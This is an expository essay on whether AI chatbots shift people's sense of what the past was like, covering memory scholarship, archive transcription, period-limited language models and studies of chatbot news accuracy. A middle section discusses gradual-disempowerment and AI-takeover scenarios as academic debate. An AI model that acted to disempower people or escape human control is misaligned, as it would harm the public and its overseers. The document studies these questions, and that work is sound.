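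The two predictions differ in the case of a normal summer. Suppose a town's average July afternoon temperature rises steadily from 20°C in 1950 to 24°C in 2030. A 40-year-old in 2030 who judges by her own lifetime will put normal at about 23°C, the average since 1990. If she asks a model whose baseline dates from around 2000, the answer will be 22.5°C. That figure is out of date, but it moves her reference point back in time and makes the warming easier to notice. If the model's baseline is centred on 2025, the answer will be 23.75°C, which hides most of the warming.

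The direction of the effect depends on whether the picture of normal in a model's answers is older or newer than the one people would otherwise have had. Frequent retraining and live web search make it newer, which reduces the lag that Öhman fears but also moves people's reference point closer to the present. A system could avoid both problems by attaching dates to its answers, giving the average for 1950 as well as for 2025. That would give people an accurate past to judge by, which is what someone worried about shifting baselines wants. It would not fully satisfy Öhman, because he wants the living to do the judging themselves.

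### Criticism from within the field

Some memory scholars think their colleagues have been too quick to announce a new era. A group of them has proposed five lines of criticism for research on generative AI. In the historical line, scholars would compare chatbots with earlier memory technologies before declaring a break, and would distrust the industry's story of inevitable progress. In the technical line, they would examine how particular systems work, including which memories get lost when a model settles on a statistical "line of best fit".

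Some scholars focus on how people use AI, noting that experts catch errors that novices miss and that people still decide when to consult a chatbot and what to do with its answer. A geopolitical criticism is that English and a few rich countries dominate the training data, which leaves other societies' memories poorly represented or missing. An environmental criticism concerns the energy and minerals that these systems consume, which memory scholars have largely ignored.

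The group's main complaint is that asking what AI does to memory is too vague, because the question covers too many things at once. They think a better question would be how chatbot use affects public memory of a particular political conflict. They call for close empirical work, but concede that their own contribution is conceptual and may feed the excitement they criticize. Their complaint applies to much of the writing described here. Hoskins argues from striking cases, Öhman from analogies, and Yasseri from a plausible mechanism.

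One of the few measurements comes from an art exhibition. Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer (2025), in *ROBOPSY PL[AI]*, gave five language models the same instructions for narrating a game in which visitors to a Vienna gallery travelled back to 1936 to find out why a former student had murdered the philosopher Moritz Schlick. The models usually named the right killer, but they sometimes invented people or brought in the physicist Ernst Mach, who was already dead. An analysis of 115 opening texts found significant differences in how the models presented the history. The stated motive also varied. ChatGPT stressed right-wing ideology, while Grok, which the researchers asked to check a transcript, attributed the murder to the killer's mental state.

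This is modest evidence against a single standard version, at least across companies. A role-playing game encourages invention, and two texts can differ in wording and tone while agreeing on the facts. Jahrmann and colleagues also set aside whether AI changes what its users remember. Answering that requires experiments on readers.

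## The argument that societies keep noticing change

Sceptics accept that AI systems now mediate what people learn about the past, but doubt that this will stop anyone noticing decline. They argue that people noticed decline through every earlier medium, that people do not believe everything they read, and that harmful change tends to provoke opposition.

### Priests, newspapers and television

Medieval Europeans learned about the distant past largely from the Church, and later generations from newspapers, schoolbooks and television. Those who controlled these sources had interests to protect, yet people still complained of decline. The Protestant reformers of the 16th century accused the Church of falling away from early Christianity, although the Church had long been the main keeper of the texts that described it. Soviet newspapers could report record harvests, but people who queued for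 food could see the shortages themselves.

In both cases people could check, because the reformers had scripture and the Soviet shoppers could see the shelves. Without an independent text or direct experience, people often missed decline. The scientists in Pauly's essay lost track of what fish stocks were originally like, and AI played no part in that. Cases where people noticed a decline are also easier to list than cases where they didn't, because nobody can name a decline that everyone missed.

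History therefore does not settle whether AI differs from earlier media in a way that matters. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) suggests one possible difference. People habitually check what others tell them for signs of hesitation, incompetence and self-interest, and provisionally accept a claim if nothing prompts doubt. Psychologists call this epistemic vigilance. A fluent, helpful explanation takes a person effort and usually indicates knowledge and goodwill. A chatbot produces one with almost no effort, whether the content is right or wrong, and has no visible motive that would arouse suspicion.

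This is a hypothesis, and Maynard leaves room for the sceptics' argument. People learn much of their vigilance, and those who came to distrust advertising during the 20th century may also get better at judging chatbots. But they may be slower to learn to judge claims about the past, because they may never find out that a description of the 1950s was inaccurate, whereas they find out within weeks that a hair tonic doesn't work.

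Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that language models also often replace traditional search. Whether that does harm depends on what people would otherwise have used, a point *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (Tappin, 2026) makes about chatbots in general. A chatbot may worsen someone's understanding of life in 1950 if it replaces research in a county archive, but will probably improve it if it replaces a guess.

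### Why people are hard to persuade

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. False material was already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user saw little of it, because most of its audience is a small group who seek it out. Making more of it does not create more demand. Misleading content is so rare compared with reliable content that AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misleading content.

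Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, returned to the subject after the 2024 elections, in which the predicted AI upheaval did not happen. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Studies covering 40 countries found that people were good at telling true news from false and were more inclined to doubt true stories than to believe false ones.

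Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, also expect AI to reinforce existing habits more than transform them. They make an exception for states that control AI development and could build their preferred narratives into the systems.

All this is good evidence that chatbots cannot easily change people's political loyalties. It is weaker evidence about reference points, which can shift without anyone abandoning a firm opinion. Most people, for example, have no opinion about how many herring there were in 1910. Simon and Altay say that people test new claims against what they already know, but people know almost nothing about subjects like this. They also allow that AI content could have more influence in "data voids", subjects on which little other information circulates. Much of the past beyond living memory fits that description.

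The 2023 paper also excludes mistakes that AI systems make without anyone intending to mislead, because it finds no clear way for them to pose a significant risk to society. But those mistakes are central to the question of reference points. Most of the paper's evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, where people have the most alternatives to a chatbot.

Distrust does not reliably protect people either. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants in which a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Warning them beforehand lowered their general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article's content afterwards did reduce its influence, but that requires somebody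 who knows the right answer. Labels did not make AI-generated messages less persuasive in a test on 1,601 Americans, reported in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026).

People may also come to trust chatbots more as they use them. MIT News describes an experiment on chatbots and news in which a fifth of participants gradually moved from relying on themselves to accepting the AI's guidance. Simon and Altay themselves expect chatbots to earn some of the trust that people give to experts as chatbots become more accurate. That would mostly be welcome, but people would then discount what chatbots tell them less, and the sceptics' argument relies on that discounting.

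Using several sources is a better defence, as long as they are independent. Simon and Altay concede in a footnote that chatbots could do more harm by taking time away from better sources than by making errors. They add that chatbots are probably more accurate than some other sources people use. The sceptics can also point to earlier warnings that proved exaggerated, including the prediction that personalized feeds would cut people off from opposing views.

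### Opposition as a brake

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that accounts of gradual decline leave out the people who would resist it. The paper examines the account of gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička objects that both accounts contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm makes the next more likely.

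He fills the gap with mechanisms from the social sciences, one of which is interpretation. If customers believe a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. In the same way, people will respond to what they think AI is doing, and their response will change what happens next.

Interpretation can then lead to organized action. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička imagines later conflicts between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced.

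Some people may grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others may show reactance, the urge to restore a freedom they feel someone is taking away. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths because their institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide slide less likely.

Together these mechanisms could produce what he calls a "social singularity", a sharp break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before any such AI exists. A prediction that AI will take over could then prove false because it leads people to prevent the takeover.

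The criticism is useful but somewhat overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss corrective feedback, and they argue that it weakens as AI replaces the people who supplied it. The dispute is about how much would remain, and Jedlička offers no estimate. His historical cases are mixed evidence, since the machine-breakers noticed the change immediately but failed to stop it, and he admits that their direct impact was often short-lived.

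The earlier toy model shows how the two sides could both be right. Suppose again that an indicator falls by 1 point a year, but that public pressure now restores a tenth of the perceived fall each year. Let *G* be the true fall so far and *s* the share of it that people's accounts preserve. Then

*Gₜ*₊₁ = *Gₜ* + 1 − 0.1 × *s* × *Gₜ*.

The decline stops when pressure restores one point a year, at *G* = 10/*s*. With an accurate record (*s* = 1), the indicator settles 10 points below its starting level. If accounts show only half the gap, it settles 20 points below, and if they show a fifth, 50 points below. Opposition limits the damage, as Jedlička expects, but the indicator falls further when people have a less accurate record of where it started.

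People can oppose a change without remembering what came before it, and they can be wrong about its cause. Jedlička says that whether AI caused a round of layoffs matters less than whom the public blames. If so, the strength of opposition is a poor guide to how well people understand what has changed.

### Noticing AI and noticing its effects

Americans are plainly reacting to AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and that data centres had become prominent in major midterm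 races.

Other polls had similar results. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71% in early May. The polls consistently show a majority, but they are weak evidence of a trend because their wording and answer options differed.

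They fit Jedlička's claim that people interpret a technology and object to it well before any catastrophe. So far, though, AI use has grown alongside disapproval. The share of Americans using AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

The polls also measure attitudes to AI, which may have little to do with awareness of what AI has changed. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still accept a chatbot's account of the past. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. Support for a local data centre fell from 37% to 12% if it would raise monthly energy bills by $50. People can notice such an increase because they have last month's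 bill, but they have no comparable record of what they used to believe about the 1990s.

### Can anything count against the claim?

The sceptics' most damaging charge is that nobody could refute the claim that a change conceals itself. Anyone making that claim could cite public alarm as a match for Christiano's scenario, in which people sense that something is wrong but cannot say what, and public calm as proof that the public's reference point has already moved.

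Elementary probability rules out having it both ways. Let *H* be the claim that AI is hiding decline. Alarm supports *H* only if

*P*(alarm | *H*) > *P*(alarm | not *H*).

If alarm is more likely when *H* is true, calm must be less likely, because the two probabilities add up to 1. Calm then counts against *H*, so anyone who defends the claim has to say in advance which reaction they expect. Jedlička has a similar problem, because a long calm would not refute him. He allows that gradual decline could continue quietly for a long time before unrest erupts "out of the blue".

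Calm means little without a record beside it. In the toy model, even people with an accurate record do not raise the alarm until year 15, so both sides expect calm in year 10. Calm in year 20 would be telling if an old ledger showed that the indicator had fallen by 20 points. Wherever a record exists that AI has not altered, the claim makes predictions that could fail:

1. Heavy AI users will place a documented past level closer to the present than similar people who seldom use AI.
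2. People who check for decline with AI tools will report smaller falls than people who work from the original record.
3. Public concern about a recorded decline will come later in places where AI answers spread early than in similar places where they spread late.

To test whether heavy users misjudge the past, researchers could score each person's estimate as

(estimate − true past level) / (present level − true past level).

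A correct answer scores 0, and an answer that repeats the present level scores 1. If a catch fell from 100 tonnes to 40 and someone puts the old figure at 70, the score is −30/−60, or 0.5. An answer that exaggerates the change gets a negative score.

The questions should cover improvements as well as declines, so that researchers can separate this error from nostalgia. A nostalgic person overrates the past on every question, so they score negative on things that got worse and positive on things that got better. Someone whose memory of the past has drifted toward the present scores positive on both.

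Researchers can still compare people who use AI with people who don't, but the second group is shrinking. In NORC's surveys, the share of Americans who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. Heavy users also differ from other people in age, education and interests, so randomly giving some people access to a chatbot would be a better test than comparing matched groups. Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others, so researchers should not assume that education protects people.

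Comparing AI tools with original records is easier. Researchers could give two groups the same archive and question, and let only one group use AI. They would have to decide on the comparison beforehand, because a bias like the one in *Who Warmed the Archives?* can work in either direction.

The prediction about delayed concern is the hardest to test. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared AI search with traditional search using 24,000 queries across 243 countries, and work like this could help show where people encounter AI answers. But countries also differ in their press, politics and schooling, and a slow decline may take decades to show.

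If heavy users erred equally in both directions, or if AI tools reported declines in full, the argument would fail for the subjects tested. Its defenders could still apply it to things nobody recorded, such as how often neighbours used to help one another, but the sceptics' charge would hold there.

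## The arguments that AI improves the record and that its controllers matter more

Much of what people did record is hard to consult. According to Minturn's *Gamechanger*, the US National Archives holds 13.5 billion pages, but its online catalogue has only about 455 million of them, or 3%, in digitized form. Even a scanned page is only a picture until someone turns it into text, and few people can read the handwriting of a Dutch clerk from 1650.

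Missing information lets baselines shift, and some historians and archivists see AI as a remedy. Others think the technology matters less than who holds the records and decides what happens to them.

### Opening the archives

To train a program to read handwriting, historians type out sample pages, and the program learns to match images of the lines to the typed text. About 30 to 40 pages are enough for one person's handwriting, according to GLOBALISE's *The (Ground) Truth is out there*. GLOBALISE is a Dutch project on the archives of the Dutch East India Company (VOC), which traded and governed colonies. Its *VOC transcriptions v2* (2024) covers 4,779,142 scans of documents from 1610 to 1796. Readers can now quickly find what the company did in a particular place. The Huygens Institute's *5 million scans VOC archives online and searchable* (2023) gives the example of Liuqiu, an island near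 Taiwan that the company depopulated in 1636.

A word search works only if the reader knows which word the clerk used. Search by meaning avoids this problem. A model converts every passage, and the reader's question, into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software then ranks the passages by how well their lists match the question's, often using

cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

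which equals 1 when lists *a* and *b* point in the same direction. If the model handles several languages, an English question about famine could find a Dutch report on failed rice harvests, and a language model could translate it. Readers would also depend less on traditional finding aids, which often reflect colonial perspectives, as Smit (2026), in *VOC Document Segmentation Dataset*, notes.

Old records can also push scientific baselines further back. Muheki (2026), in *From Paper to Proof*, used machine transcription on over 9,000 images of weather records to study warming in the Congo Basin. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) tested a way to estimate from old written surveys how common species were before modern monitoring began. In best-worst scaling, a language model sees a few descriptions at a time and picks the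 ones that imply the most and the fewest animals. These picks produce scores that rank abundance but do not estimate the number of animals. Each description's score is its number of "most" picks minus its number of "fewest" picks, divided by the number of times it appeared.

### What the error rates mean

The usual measure of a transcription's accuracy is its character error rate, which is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct it, divided by the length of the correct text. *Reading the Registers of Honorius III without Manual Line Transcription* (2026) reports a rate of 7.1% for the registers of a 13th-century pope, counting only lines that the researchers could match to an expert's text. The rate was 15.9% over whole pages, including marginal notes and lines read in the wrong order.

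The share of wrong words is normally three to four times the character error rate, according to *Unlocking the Archives* (2024), so a character error rate of 7.1% would mean errors in more than a fifth of the words. Error rates are lower for other material. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports reducing them to 1.53% of characters and 4.93% of words for old newspapers. The historian Mark Humphries got character error rates below 2% with language models on 50 English documents from the 18th and 19th centuries, compared with about 8% for specialized software, according to AI-Radar's *LLMs Uncover Secrets of Handwritten History*.

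The acceptable error rate depends on the task. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) found that one task in the study of Greek papyri still worked when 20% of characters were wrong, while another needed no more than 3% to be wrong.

A low error rate can also hide worse errors. Readers can easily correct "strategicallv", but they have no reason to suspect a mistake when the agency AGFD is transcribed as ACFD. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) found that when general-purpose AI models got a letter wrong, the result was a real word far more often than expected by chance. Older software mostly produced non-words, which a spelling check can catch. Some models also invent text. *CHURRO* (2025) describes one that could not read an 18th-century Dutch letter and produced the Dutch for "This is a letter".

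For reference points, the most worrying AI inventions are modern details added to old texts. The developers of a language model trained on old books found that newer AI transcribers were more accurate than conventional software but inserted modern facts into the text. These insertions bias the record toward the present, even though people are supposed to be able to use that record to correct such bias. Readers can catch the errors if the archive keeps the scan beside the transcription, as the newspaper system does by showing original documents with its answers. The errors would be much harder to catch once the transcription had been used as training data or to produce a figure in a table.

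Digitization is also selective. The Dutch National Archives plans to scan about 10% of its holdings over 15 years, according to Potter, who writes about archives. If historians search that tenth and neglect the rest, whoever chose what to scan will have influenced what they find.

People also have to be able to find the material. According to an article in the German newspaper Politik & Kultur, there have never been more high-quality sources on the Holocaust, but search engines and chatbots increasingly determine whether anyone sees them. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Germans, 18.6% of the Americans and 12.7% of the Germans said they had used chatbots to learn about the Holocaust.

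### Models that stop at a date

Some researchers train language models only on text from before a cutoff date, so that the models learn nothing about the present. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), has a 1913 cutoff. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) takes the same approach with Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) with classical Chinese.

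Developers start from scratch because, as *History LLMs* by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth puts it, ordinary models cannot forget. A user can tell a modern chatbot to answer as if it were 1930, but its probabilities still come largely from later writing. Underwood found no evidence that such instructions produced convincing results. If a model is trained only on older text, the probabilities it assigns to the words after "A married woman taking a paying job is" reflect what people printed at the time. Its developers can also keep it unchanged, so that it gives the same probabilities in 2050 as in 2026, whereas commercial chatbots change whenever their owners replace them.

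Historians hope to use these probabilities to study which ideas were ordinary at a given time. They could measure how probable a model rates advice from a 1910 conduct book in different countries or kinds of writing. They could also study what people expected. Levine and colleagues measured the probability that talkie assigned to short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The probabilities fell for events after the model's cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues found a similar fall in several dated models, while a modern model's probabilities stayed nearly flat.

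A dated model can also change how living people see the past. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to talk with either talkie or a modern model and to predict its moral judgments. Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people today, and people 100 years ago, valued being kind, honest and good. Talkie lowered their average rating of the past from 5.49 to 4.66, while the modern model lowered it only from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings of the present did not change significantly in either group. Participants initially thought morals had declined, but those who talked to talkie no longer thought so, on average, afterward.

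This is direct evidence that a conversation with AI can shift people's reference point, and the shift here was probably toward the truth. Surveys repeated over decades show little change in how people rate the morals of their contemporaries, though the surveys do not go back 100 years. But the researchers measured the effect within minutes, and participants knew which model was historical. The exercise also steered them toward subjects such as married women's work, where old attitudes look worst, so it may have taught them more about sexism in 1930 than about kindness. An equally persuasive model with a false picture of the past might shift people's reference point just as far in the wrong direction.

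### What dated models leave out and let in

Books overrepresent the people who wrote and published them. Harvard's library supplied 97.7% of TypewriterLM's text, so the model reflects what one American university collected and kept. For *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked 70 copies of talkie about themselves. Their answers overwhelmingly described men, often living in London and with professions such as physician and journalist. He also asked 100 copies what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. Talkie's cutoff is 1930, but it blends many decades, so it is a poor guide to what was normal in any one year.

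Later material also leaks in. Library catalogues sometimes date a journal by its first issue, so a 1960s volume can pass as a pre-1913 work. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to this kind of mistake. Talkie can give details of the division of Germany after the Second World War, although The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports a conversation in which its output expressed doubt that such a war would happen.

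In tests, dated models correctly described less than 1% of events after their cutoffs. But even talkie, the best of them, gave the right year and correct details for only 34.5% of earlier events, so some of the failures on later events reflect the models' poor knowledge of events in general. Leaked values are harder to test for than leaked events, and they can enter when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude, to judge talkie's answers during this stage, and concede that this made talkie's behaviour less true to its period.

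There is also a trade-off between fidelity and skill. In *Chronologic*, talkie was the best of the open models at assigning higher probabilities to genuine period answers than to false ones. But at writing passages suited to a particular time and social setting, talkie scored 32.9 out of 100, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4. The modern models still tended toward caricature, such as excessively pious female characters. Readers may not be able to tell genuine period writing from imitations. In *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026), two humanities scholars mistook about 40% of genuine Victorian excerpts for machine-written text.

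### Who controls the record

A transcription program cannot read a file that somebody burned. The anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued in *Silencing the Past* (1995) that power influences history when people create sources, when archives collect them, when historians retrieve them and when societies decide which stories matter. AI mostly affects retrieval, so people who hold this view expect the older forms of control to matter at least as much as AI does.

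People who argue that control of the record matters more than AI can cite many cases from before AI. Nikolai Yezhov ran Stalin's secret police during the Great Terror and appeared beside him in a photograph taken at the Moscow–Volga Canal. After Yezhov's execution in 1940, retouchers removed him from the photograph and filled the space with water. As Britain gave up its colonies, officials burned some files and shipped others to London. The Foreign Office acknowledged a hidden store of the shipped files only in 2011, when elderly Kenyans were suing over abuse in British detention camps.

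Closing an archive can hide a record as effectively as destroying it. In 1939 the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany secretly agreed to divide eastern Europe, and Soviet governments denied the agreement for decades. The United States published the text in 1948 from a surviving German microfilm copy, but Moscow did not admit the agreement existed until 1989.

The microfilm helped because the Soviet government did not control it. Suppose ten archives each hold a copy of a file and each has a 50% chance of destroying it over a century. If they decide independently, the chance of losing every copy is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If one ministry decides for all ten, the chance is 50%. On this view, publishers' blocks on web archiving and state rules for chatbots are new versions of an old problem, which is who controls the record. Easily made AI forgeries make deception easier, but they do the most damage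 where nobody else holds the original.

Control explains only part of why societies forget. The fisheries scientists Pauly described forgot how many fish there used to be without any censorship, and the planners who ignored the old Dogger Bank records were free to use them. Controllers can also fail to change what people believe about the past. Many people in the Baltic states never accepted Moscow's account of the 1939 Nazi-Soviet pact, and about two million of them joined hands across the region on the pact's 50th anniversary.

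### What each view predicts

Those who think AI opens the record agree with the alarmed writers that missing information about the past is the main danger, but they expect AI to reduce it. Those who stress control share the alarmed writers' fear of losing independent records and the sceptics' doubt that AI is special. They are less confident than the sceptics that people will notice decline anyway. The views differ most clearly in two situations:

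| View | Independent records, heavy AI use | Controlled records, little AI use |
|---|---|---|
| AI shifts the sense of normal | People place the past too close to the present | AI causes no shift |
| Societies keep noticing change | Little shift | People notice what they can experience or check elsewhere |
| AI opens the record | People judge the past more accurately | Closed records stay unread |
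| Control matters most | Little shift | People's reference points move toward the controller's version |

The argument that AI makes the historical record more accessible would be supported if chatbots answered questions about history accurately, or if people remembered more after reading AI summaries. The best evidence would be a change in practice, such as conservation planners adopting older baselines after an archive became searchable. If archives became searchable but chatbots kept answering from recent web pages, most users would not benefit.

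If control matters most, baselines should shift wherever records lose their independence, whether or not people use AI. The claim would be weaker if heavy chatbot users misjudged the past in the ways the alarmed writers predict even in countries with open archives. It is difficult to test where a state tightens control of archives and chatbots at the same time, so researchers need cases where the archives closed first. Russia's Supreme Court ordered the closure of Memorial, the organization that documented Soviet repression, in December 2021, 11 months before the release of ChatGPT. If knowledge of the labour camps has since fallen as much among young Russians who rarely use chatbots as among those who use them daily, AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

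## How accurately AI systems report news and history

The alarmed writers expect AI answers to misdescribe the past in a consistent direction, while the optimists expect the answers to be good enough to correct people's ignorance. Both expectations depend on how often the answers are wrong and in which direction. Most of the evidence is about news, but it is still relevant to reference points because people need accurate accounts of both the present and the past to judge whether something has got worse.

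### The broadcasters' study

One of the largest tests is a study the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked four assistants the same 30 questions in 14 languages: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, an AI search service. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, and 271 journalists graded 2,709 of them without knowing which assistant had produced each one.

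The journalists checked whether each answer was accurate, whether the cited sources supported it, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it gave a non-expert enough context. They also looked for opinions the assistant had added that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. On each point they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

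About 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Sourcing problems explain nearly all of that gap. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

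An answer with a sourcing problem can still be true. Gemini often credited a broadcaster without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. The EBU suspects its own prompts encouraged this, because each began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Few ordinary users write that, so Gemini's 76% may overstate how badly it does in normal use.

Problems with accuracy and context matter more for reference points. For example, ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. According to its source, researchers recorded 219 events, had enough information to study 29, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. The figures 25 and 219 were both correct, but the answer would lead a reader to think the effect was rare.

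The assistants did well on simple facts. Only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue other than sourcing. The figure was 38% for "Is climate change getting better?", which requires comparing the present with the past.

### How far to trust the 45%

The BBC had run a similar test by itself and published it in February 2025, so its own answers show whether the assistants improved. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. The standard error of that difference, a measure of how much it would typically vary by chance, is

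√(0.51 × 0.49/362 + 0.37 × 0.63/237) ≈ 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. A 14-point fall is therefore unlikely to be luck. Accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, about 1.6 standard errors, which could be.

Another difference is that the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used only free versions because most people have those. This probably hid some of the improvement. But the organizers had to choose questions further ahead in the second round, so they included fewer fast-moving stories. These are hard for assistants, so having fewer of them may have made the improvement look larger.

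The broadcasters have an interest in the result. They want prominent links to their work and more control over how AI companies use it, and they are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws, according to an EBU press release (2025). CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is among the media organizations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the journalists from favouring one over another, but they still knew they were grading AI and had no human-written answers for comparison. Some broadcasters may also have graded more strictly than others. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, though differences in language could also explain that.

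These points don't make the published examples wrong. In one, a Dutch broadcaster asked Copilot who the pope was, and Copilot named Francis but gave the date of his death in the same answer.

### Newspapers make mistakes too

In 2005 the journalism scholar Scott Maier published a survey of 4,800 people whom 14 American newspapers had cited as sources. These sources found errors in 61% of the local news and feature stories, one of the highest rates in almost 70 years of such surveys.

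That does not mean newspapers are less accurate than chatbots. Maier's respondents knew the events at first hand, and they counted small slips and matters of judgement, such as a misleading emphasis. The journalists who graded the AI answers checked them against their own expertise and professional sourcing (DW, 2025), so an answer that repeated a newspaper's mistake could pass. Because assistants draw on news reports, their own errors add to those the reporters made.

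The EBU acknowledges that all news organizations make such errors but argues that they have robust ways of correcting them. Maier's later work casts doubt on this. In 2007 he reported that newspapers had corrected only about 2% of the factually flawed articles he examined. Newspapers still have an advantage, because an uncorrected mistake stays in print, where a historian can compare it with other sources.

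### Newer chatbots

The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat its study regularly. Other groups tested newer systems in 2026 and found better results on plain questions.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o mini, all with web search. For 14 days in February 2026, they turned each day's BBC reports in six languages into multiple-choice questions, 2,100 in total. The systems picked the right answer 88% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, and GPT-5 scored 85%.

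Multiple choice made the task easier. When the researchers removed the answer options in a one-day check, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. Choosing from five ready-made answers also gives a system few chances to state a fact but omit its date or uncertainty. This may partly explain why only 1.5% of the errors involved a dropped qualifier, such as "proposed" before a law.

More than 70% of the errors arose in the search stage, when a system found nothing useful or found a page with different details. These errors lowered accuracy most in Hindi, to 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages, partly because the systems turned to English pages. For example, when asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, they relied on English sources that gave 10–12%, while the BBC's Hindi report gave 7%. The English figure was not necessarily false, because it covered a different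 scope and period. Similar substitutions recurred in systems from all four companies, which would not happen if the mistakes were random.

The systems did much worse when a question contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail of a real event, such as who did something or when, and put 100 of these questions to each of four systems. Accuracy fell from 88–96% on ordinary questions to 19–70% on the altered ones. GPT-5 treated the false detail as true 64% of the time. The researchers designed the questions to mislead and used only English, so these figures do not show how often ordinary users get such answers.

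People also ask chatbots about falsehoods that are already circulating. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In July 2026 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. They asked each chatbot about each story twice, once neutrally and once as if the story were true. The chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time.

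According to NewsGuard (2025), 11 chatbots tested in June 2025 debunked false claims in 60% of their answers and repeated false information in 28%. This is only a rough sign of progress, because the claims and chatbots differed from those tested earlier. In NPR's more informative comparison with ordinary search, chatbots challenged false stories more often than the first page of results did. Someone who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore be better informed on such questions.

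Chatbots also decline fewer questions than they used to. NewsGuard found that they gave no answer to 31% of its prompts in August 2024 and to none a year later. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's view that this change made them more likely to repeat falsehoods about breaking news. Answering every question could also do harm on historical subjects, where the honest answer is often that nobody kept a record.

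### Summaries in search results

The AI summaries above search results did worse than chatbots in NPR's test. They debunked most of the false stories, but left them unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did. Google's summaries did best, and Microsoft Bing's did worst, debunking fewer than half.

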